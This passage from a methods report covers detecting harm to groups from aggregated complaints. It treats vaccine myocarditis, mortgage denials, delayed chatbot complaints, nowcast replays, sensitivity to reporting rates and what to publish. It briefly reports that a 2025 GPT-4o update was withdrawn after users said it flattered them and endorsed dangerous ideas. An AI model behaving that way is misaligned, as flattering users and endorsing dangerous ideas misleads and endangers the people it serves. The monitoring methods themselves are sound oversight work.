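The first experiment measures how soon the test could have detected myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in young men after Covid-19 vaccination. Researchers suspected a problem in early 2021 from individual cases, but only later analyses established which group was most affected. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* replays the VAERS reports that mention myocarditis in the order they arrived. For each of 29 groups, defined by age, sex or both, it compares the group's share of these reports with its estimated share of vaccinated people. The test allows a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

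Every test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The table gives the number of reports needed and the date in 2021.

| Test | β = 2 | β = 2.5 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-test, approximate guarantee | 34 (22 February) | 49 (10 March) | 70 (30 March) |
| Betting test | 61 (23 March) | 69 (28 March) | 80 (5 April) |
| Z-test, exact guarantee | 69 (28 March) | 74 (31 March) | 111 (20 April) |

The tests flagged boys aged 12 to 17 next, after 241 to 612 reports, between 8 May and 6 June. US regulators did not authorise vaccination for ages 12 to 15 until 10 May. Chance also affects how quickly a test flags a group. When the team shuffled the reports 100 times and tested with β = 2, the betting test flagged at least one group within the first 100 reports in about 80 shuffles, the approximate Z-test in all 100, and the exact Z-test in about 20.

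This is good evidence that a few dozen reports can identify a badly affected group. But the team knew in hindsight to search for myocarditis, and someone watching every symptom at once would need higher thresholds. The choice of β = 2 also assumes that no group sends false reports at more than twice the overall reporting rate. Under that assumption, the flag shows only that the group's rate of myocarditis was above zero. It does not show that the vaccine caused the cases, since young men are more prone to myocarditis even without a vaccine.

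### Mortgage denials

The second experiment is harder because some of the reports are false. It uses 2019 data on about 183,000 people who were refused a mortgage by one of three large US lenders. A refusal counts as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The team simulated who would complain, then checked whether the first of 115 groups to trigger an alarm had in fact suffered more of these refusals. The table shows averages for the betting test over 100 random orderings.

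| Who complains | Reports before alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports before alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of applicants with healthy finances, 10% of those with the worst | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| 10% of applicants with healthy finances, 90% of those with the worst | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

When most complaints came from people with poor finances, alarms came sooner but concerned groups with a slightly lower risk. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the waiting time 11 to 26 times as long. The paper recommends starting with a small β and later testing larger values on the same data, which the method allows.

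The approximate Z-test needed 60 to 85 reports at β = 1.2, but the groups it flagged had somewhat lower risks, from 1.50 to 1.62. The exact Z-test needed 1,065 to 2,002 reports. At β = 1.8, it raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in any of the 100 runs where applicants with healthy finances complained most.

The flagged groups' risks were higher than the theory guaranteed. In the third row, one group sent 2.7 times as many reports per harm as average, so the guaranteed minimum, β/b, was only 0.44 at β = 1.2. However, the simulation made the chance of complaining depend only on finances, so applicants of different races or ages with the same finances were equally likely to complain. That may not be true of real applicants, and the test would be less reliable if one group distrusted the complaints process.

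### What late reports do to an alarm

Neither experiment models the delay between a harm and its report. With a chatbot, that delay can make an alarm point to the wrong model version. If the invented company releases a new version on Monday, 90 of the 100 complaints it receives that week will concern conversations with the old one. An alarm based on report dates would probably reflect harm from the old version, and rolling back the release would restore that version.

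Similarly, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in late April 2025 and withdrew it about a week later, after users complained that it flattered them and endorsed dangerous ideas. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* notes that many of the "spiritual delusions" reported around the same time had already been developing for weeks. Since the update could not fully explain these cases, withdrawing it was not a complete remedy.

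The company can treat each version as a group, as drug regulators might treat each batch of a medicine, but it has to adjust each version's expected share of complaints for delay. After one week, the new version accounts for a sixth of the last six weeks' conversations but normally only 10% of the week's complaints, because complaints arrive late. If the new version doubled the harm rate, it would draw 20 of every 110 complaints instead of 10 of every 100, raising its share to 18%. That is only 1.1 times its share of conversations, so a test that used that share as the expected value would hardly detect the increase. It is 1.8 times the 10% expected after adjusting for delay.

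Groups that report faster can also set off an alarm without suffering more harm. Suppose a new product has two groups of users with equal use, and each group will eventually send 50 complaints about the first week's conversations. If 30% of the first group's complaints arrive in that week but only 6% of the second's, the company receives 15 complaints from the first group and 3 from the second. The first group then accounts for 83% of the complaints but only 50% of the use. Once enough cohorts are complete, both groups will send 50 complaints a week, but the test may already have raised an alarm. The order of alarms is therefore a poor ranking of severity. Group size also affects the order, because the tests tend to flag the larger of two equally overrepresented groups first.

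A company can avoid part of this problem by randomly assigning users to the old or new version during the same weeks. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, point out that most anytime-valid methods assume a fixed order of cases. When outcomes are delayed, the version a user receives can change when the outcome arrives, and therefore the order of cases. They therefore compare running totals by calendar date. For the chatbot, this would estimate how many more complaints would have arrived by today if everyone had used the new version instead of the old one. A new version that only made people complain sooner would still look worse for a while.

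Another option is to test the same period again as more reports arrive. *Refining Historical Limits Method to Improve Disease Cluster Detection* describes how New York City's health department did this for diseases whose reports arrived late. It analysed each four-week period on the following Monday, then repeated the analysis on the next four Mondays. The later analyses can detect clusters that the first one missed, but each adds another chance of a false alarm, which a company would need to allow for.

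Old reports can also change. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, give an example with four illnesses after vaccination, each with a one in three chance of falling in the risk period if the vaccine is harmless. All four fall in it, which has a probability of 1.2%, so the test raises an alarm. Then a correction to a record moves one case outside the period. The probability of three or more cases in it is 11.1%, far above the 2.5% allowed for that test. Silva and Maro propose deciding in advance how many records might change and setting thresholds strict enough that an alarm would still stand if they did. A chatbot company could do the same for complaints that its reviewers might later reject.

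The most damaging problem may be a burst of linked complaints. The betting test assumes that each report is independent of earlier ones. Suppose a television programme for older viewers prompts 18 people over 65 to complain in a row. With a stake of 0.5, their group's wealth rises 222-fold, which alone is enough to pass the threshold for ten groups. If the company treated the burst as a single report, the wealth would rise only 1.35-fold.

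Removing duplicates solves the easy part of this problem. Since May 2025, the public VAERS files have included later reports about the same patient, so anyone repeating the myocarditis test on these files would have to remove those reports first. Complaints from different people who saw the same programme are harder to recognise, although the complaint form could ask what prompted each person to write.

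### Aggregated individual reporting

The tests need a system that collects reports. Dai, Raji, Recht and Chen propose a standing one in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain findings lead to action agreed in advance. For example, if reports showed a pattern of dangerous flattery by ChatGPT, OpenAI might restore an earlier model. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for similar reporting systems, modelled on those in healthcare and transport.

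The main argument for collecting reports is that users find failures nobody thought to test for. Analysing the reports together matters because one bad experience may be an accident, while many similar ones suggest a fault in the system. At the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, individual complaints get a response because the bureau forwards each one to the bank concerned, which has to reply. But Dai and her co-authors know of no enforcement or legislation that came from analysing the complaints together, although academic researchers have found problematic trends in the same data.

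Some existing projects come close to the proposal. A hospital system collected clinicians' notes about an AI tool that writes up medical appointments and searched them for types of error that could endanger patients. Mozilla's RegretsReporter, a browser extension, gathered reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos and that non-English speakers fared worst.

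Public posts can serve as informal reports. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) tracks topics in a Reddit forum and compares their timing with model releases. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o appeared in May 2024, and an analyst could have noticed this almost as it happened. But without usage data, the analyst could not have told from the posts whether the new model caused the growth.

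The proposal's authors acknowledge several practical objections:

- Reports may be too noisy or biased to use, and people may try to manipulate the result, as when crowds flood a product with hostile reviews. A coordinated campaign would affect the betting test just as the television programme did.
- Too few people may take part.
- A developer that runs its own system can ignore the findings or keep them secret. YouTube never disclosed whether it changed its algorithm in response to Mozilla's study.
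- Outside organisations often depend on foundation grants, and many projects close when the money runs out.

The paper treats these problems as reasons to design the systems carefully, not to avoid building them. That seems right for detecting unexpected failures, where even a biased set of reports can be useful. It is less convincing for comparing groups, because the test requires each group's share of use and an outside administrator usually sees little beyond the reports. Unless developers publish those shares, only the developers can run the test properly.

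### When to act without a rate

An alarm can be a good reason to investigate long before there is enough evidence for a conclusion. If the invented company receives an alarm about pension advice, it can review 200 random pension conversations and expect to find 12 harmful ones. A random sample of 200 from all the chatbot's conversations would contain 0.4 on average. The pension audit gives a rough harm rate for pension conversations within a day or two, but not for the chatbot as a whole.

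Sometimes the company should act even earlier than that. A useful rule is to ask whether the confirmed complaints would justify the action if they were the only cases. If three users have lost their savings because the chatbot gives an outdated tax deadline, correcting the deadline is worthwhile even if no one else was harmed. A single credible report of a death or serious injury may be enough to justify suspending a feature. Temporary and reversible steps need less evidence than permanent ones, so OpenAI could reasonably withdraw the GPT-4o update without knowing how many people it had harmed.

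The rule fails when the action itself hurts users. Ending all pension advice would remove it from 25,000 conversations a week, most of which do no harm. The company needs the audit to make that decision, because the week's 15 complaints could represent 15 harms or, as in this example, 1,500. A relative risk would not be enough either, because 1.4 times a very low rate is still low.

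## Testing an estimate before relying on it

A company that is considering ending its chatbot's pension advice needs a harm rate it can trust. It can replay past weeks to test its correction for late complaints, and simulate missing labels to test how well a method works without them. Neither test provides the reporting probability r, so the company also has to check how much its estimated harm rate changes across the plausible values of r.

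### Replaying past weeks

A replay uses only the complaints the company had on a past date and compares the resulting estimate with the final count. For the invented chatbot, the steps are:

1. Choose a past Monday and restore the complaint records as they stood that day.
2. Estimate the eventual total for each open cohort, with an interval, from those records alone.
3. Compare each estimate with the cohort's count at a fixed age, such as six weeks.
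4. Repeat this for every Monday of the past year and calculate how often the intervals contained the final count.

The first step requires saved copies of the data, because the company may have since merged duplicate complaints or removed rejected ones. *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting* (2025) recommends freezing the data on set dates and archiving each version.

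If the 95% intervals are sound, a year of first-week estimates should produce two or three misses. Six or more would happen by chance in only about 4% of years, assuming the weeks are independent. But very wide intervals would also pass this test, so the analyst should score their width too. For a 95% interval from l to u, the interval score is

(u − l) + 40 · (distance from the interval to the final count, if it falls outside),

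and lower is better. An interval of 48 to 184 scores 136 when the final count is 100. An interval of 90 to 110 scores 20 in that case, but 420 if the final count is 120.

The most realistic test of this kind took place during the Covid-19 pandemic. Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, published their test plan in advance and collected estimates from eight methods every day for five months, so nobody could adjust a method to fit a known outcome. Most methods removed about 80% of the error in the raw counts, but almost all gave intervals that were too narrow. The two methods with the best-calibrated intervals based them on the size of their past errors.

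The failures followed patterns that a chatbot company could look for:

| Pattern in the replay | Cause in Germany | Possible cause for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates are slightly low, and intervals miss most often for older dates | Most teams allowed for delays of only about 40 days, but reports were still arriving after 70 | The company closes cohorts too early |
| Estimates are suddenly much too low | Overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony fell behind with their reports | The support team has a backlog |
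| Estimates are too high just before the counts fall | Bremen removed faulty records | Reviewers reject a batch of complaints |
| Estimates based on a related count stay too high | One model predicted admissions from positive tests, and the Omicron variant made cases milder | A safer version draws fewer complaints per conversation |

The result of a test also depends on which count is treated as final. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, replayed a chain ladder method on the same German data. Its 95% intervals contained the later count 96% of the time. However, they left out reports that took longer than 40 days, so their test would not have shown whether the method missed them.

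Their replay exposed a programming error in an earlier version of the method, because two programs with the same settings gave different answers. It also measured how much less accurate estimates can be when groups share one delay curve. Reports about children under five arrived faster than average, so the national curve made the estimates for them too high and more than doubled their error score.

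Intervals can have good average coverage and still fail for a whole month, because misses can cluster in time (*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, 2026). If the chatbot's intervals fail in only three weeks of the year, their coverage is 94%, but those could be the three weeks after a new model version is released, when the company most needs them. If better intervals are not available, the company can at least publish how often its intervals have contained the true rate. *Community Odour Reports as a Forecastable Sensor of Fugitive Emissions* (2026) reports coverage for its statistical comparisons, where it ranged from 63% to 91%.

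A replay compares predicted complaints with actual complaints, so even a perfect match can't show how much harm goes unreported. Suppose a redesign hides the chatbot's complaint form and the reporting rate r falls from 5% to 1%. The next cohort draws 2 complaints in its first week, the analyst predicts a total of 20, and 20 arrive, so the replay shows no error. But dividing 20 by the old r gives an estimate of 400 harms, when there were 2,000.

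### Deleting labels at random

A simulation can include the harms that a replay leaves out. The analyst starts with cases whose true labels are known, hides some of the labels and checks whether a method recovers the truth.

Analysts usually hide labels by deleting them at random. Gomes and colleagues recommend trying several deletion rates, and one study they cite removed between 90% and 99% of labels. If an analyst deleted 99% of the labels in one of the chatbot's cohorts, about 10,000 would remain. About 20 of those would indicate harm, which still gives the correct rate of 0.2%. Random deletion therefore tests whether a method can work with few labels, but even the crudest estimate will be correct on average.

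Evaluations of delayed labels often use continuous re-evaluation, which scores several predictions for the same case:

1. The classifier makes a first prediction when the case arrives.
2. It predicts again as labels for other cases arrive and update it.
3. It makes a final prediction just before the case's own label arrives.
4. The analyst scores all these predictions against the label.

A classifier might at first give a conversation about a tax deadline a 0.2% chance of harm, then raise this to 5% after other users complain about the same answer. If its later predictions are no more accurate than its first ones, the incoming labels are not helping it with older cases.

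*When Does Oversampling Help?* used this approach to test 15 classifiers on 12 streams, comparing each first prediction with one made 100 labels later. The later predictions recovered performance lost to delay when the data were changing, but not when the data were stable. The study's recommendations, which weighed performance against computing resources, were based on artificial streams and did not carry over to real ones. A company should therefore be cautious about choosing a method based on its results in someone else's simulation.

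Continuous re-evaluation assumes that every label eventually arrives. Gomes and colleagues suggest adapting it to score only the cases whose labels arrive. But if the only labels are true complaints, every scored case is harmful, so a classifier that ended up labeling every conversation harmful would get a perfect final score.

### Deleting labels the way complaints do

A better test hides labels according to the same factors that keep users from complaining. The simulation below has 1,000,000 conversations and 2,000 harms, split equally between a vocal group and a quiet one. Severe harms are a fifth as likely as other harms to produce a complaint, and their complaints take twice as long to arrive.

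| Type of conversation | Number | Chance of keeping its label | Labels left on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 998,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Ordinary harm, vocal group | 950 | 8% | 76 |
| Ordinary harm, quiet group | 950 | 2% | 19 |
| Severe harm, vocal group | 50 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| Severe harm, quiet group | 50 | 0.4% | 0.2 |

The analyst gives each method only the labels that would have arrived by a certain date, but keeps the hidden ones for scoring. After many runs with different random deletions, a sound method should be right on average, and about 95% of its 95% intervals should contain the true rate. Once all the complaints have arrived, the methods described earlier would give these average results:

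| Method | Estimated harm rate (true rate 0.2%) |
|---|---|
| Share of harmful cases among the labelled ones | 100% |
| Complaints divided by conversations | 0.0096% |
| Complaints divided by an r learned from the complaints, with a perfect classifier | 0.14% |
| Complaints divided by the true average r, 4.8% | 0.2% |

The last method passes only because the simulation gives it the correct value of r, so the analyst should also include runs in which the chance of keeping a label changes halfway through.

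Estimates for severe harms need to be scored separately. Complaints about these harms take twice as long to arrive as other complaints, so only 55% arrive within six weeks. This lowers each cohort's total by less than half a complaint, which nobody would notice, but over a year the company would miss about 23 of 52 complaints about severe harms.

The analyst can also add a few mistaken complaints, to see how far they raise each method's estimate.

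### Recent tests with non-random labels

Few studies have tested methods under conditions this difficult. Prati and de Faria came closest, in simulations where the true label affected which labels appeared or when. They measured the error in recall, first using only the labelled cases and then filling in missing labels with calibrated scores.

| Missing or late labels | Error, labelled cases only | Error after filling in |
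|---|---|---|
| Among flagged cases, true positives are six times as likely to get a label | −0.277 | +0.031 |
| Labels for positives arrive later, but every label arrives | −0.003 | +0.055 |
| Labels for positives arrive later, and 90% of flagged cases never get one | −0.438 | +0.094 |

The correction helped greatly when labels were missing but made the estimate worse when they were only late. A company should therefore test a correction on the combination of label problems in its own data. It should also check more than one measure, because on real records of network attacks, the corrected estimate of recall was almost exactly right, but the estimate of specificity, the share of harmless cases the classifier recognises, was about 0.07 too low. These tests were easier than estimating from complaints, because every case the classifier did not flag eventually received a label.

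Other studies test only how well a method ranks cases, which does not show whether an estimated harm rate is right. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026), for example, labelled only 10% of positive cases and made the most obvious ones up to about seven times as likely to be labelled as the least obvious. Its method ranked cases well under these conditions.

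Wu and Wang (2025), in *Informative missingness and its implications in semi-supervised learning*, explain that the pattern of missing labels can contain information, and that modelling it sometimes produces a better classifier than having every label. Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, shows that missing labels can mislead a classifier when the delay depends on the label. Gaikwad's performance guarantees assume that the learner already knows how likely an unlabelled case is to be positive. For the chatbot, that is the chance that a conversation without a complaint was harmful, which is almost the same as the unknown harm rate.

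Checking an estimate against independent data gives more reason for confidence. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trained a model on both residents' reports and government inspection ratings, which serve as a kind of audit. On real data, a model trained only on reports predicted reports better than the combined model did, with a correlation of 0.54 compared with 0.24, but the combined model predicted the inspectors' ratings better. A company that chose its model by how well it predicted complaints could therefore choose the one that is worse at finding harm.

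### Trying other reporting probabilities

The next check is to recalculate the harm rate for every plausible value of r. The table uses 100 eventual complaints per 1,000,000 conversations, and the last column shows the rate if half of those complaints are false.

| Reporting probability, r | Harms if all complaints are true | Harm rate if all are true | Harm rate if half are false |
|---|---|---|---|
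| 2% | 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 5% | 2,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 500 | 0.05% | 0.025% |

The estimate varies tenfold with r alone. Chance variation in the 100 complaints matters far less. With r fixed at 5%, it gives a range of about 0.16% to 0.24%. If a company published only that narrow range, readers would think it knew the harm rate much better than it does.

A wide range can still be enough for a decision. Suppose the company would withdraw a feature if the harm rate exceeded 0.1%. If there are no false complaints, the rate exceeds that threshold whenever r is below 10%, so the company needs to know only whether r is below 10%. The audit of 20,000 conversations would be enough to tell, since it put r between about 3.5% and 7.2%, but the audit of 2,000 would not, since its range of 2% to 18% includes values on both sides of 10%.

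Severe harms should have a separate table. *Counting the Uncounted*, which studies pregnancies mentioned in police crash reports, assumes one recording probability for serious crashes and another for the rest, then repeats its analysis for many combinations of the two. For the chatbot, one severe complaint a week would imply 20 severe harms if r for those harms were 5%, but 200 if it were 0.5%. If there were also 1,900 other harms, the higher figure would raise the total by less than 10%, so a table of totals would hide the tenfold difference in severe harms.

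### When complaints set a minimum

The company can avoid assuming a value for r if it only needs a minimum. Suppose reviewers confirm 90 of a cohort's complaints. At least 90 harms then occurred, so the cohort's harm rate was at least 0.009%, provided that:

- each complaint describes a different harm that meets the definition
- each harm came from a conversation in that cohort
- reviewers were right that the chatbot caused it
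- the company knows how many conversations the cohort contained.

Predicted complaints cannot count towards this minimum because they may never arrive. The analyst should also leave out disputed cases, such as a psychotic episode on which clinicians disagree. The minimum applies only to that week, which may have been unusually bad by chance. To set a minimum for the chatbot's long-run average, the analyst can use the lower 95% limit for a count of 90, which is about 75 harms a week.

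A lower limit on the harm rate cannot show that a chatbot is safe, since here the limit is less than a twentieth of the true rate. Stoner and colleagues describe methods that treat under-reported counts only as lower limits, and note that such methods cannot measure how severe the under-reporting is.

### What to publish with an estimate

A published harm rate should come with enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation and question its assumptions. The table gives this detail for the invented chatbot's week 30 cohort, as of three weeks after the conversations.

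| Item | Statement for this estimate |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.2% of conversations, 95% interval 0.13% to 0.31% |
| Definition of harm | The user loses money by following a wrong answer |
| Exposure | 1,000,000 conversations on all topics in week 30, all with one model version |
| Age of cohort | Three weeks, with 55 complaints received: 50 confirmed, 5 undecided and none rejected |
| Delay model | Growth factors from the previous year, with a longest delay of six weeks, predict 100 complaints in total; in a replay, the 95% intervals held for 49 of 52 cohorts |
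| Reporting probability and its source | 5%, interval 3.5% to 7.2%, from an audit of week 20; assumes no change since then |
| Audit design | Random sample of 20,000 conversations, with 40 harms found; assumes that reviewers made no mistakes and transcripts revealed every loss |
| Sensitivity | 0.5% if r is 2%, and 0.05% if r is 20% |
| Minimum | 0.005%, from the 50 confirmed complaints |
| Revisions | 0.16% after one week and 0.22% after two; final revision due at six weeks |

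The interval in the first row accounts for chance variation in both the complaints and the audit, but not for a change in r, so readers need the audit's date as well as its result.
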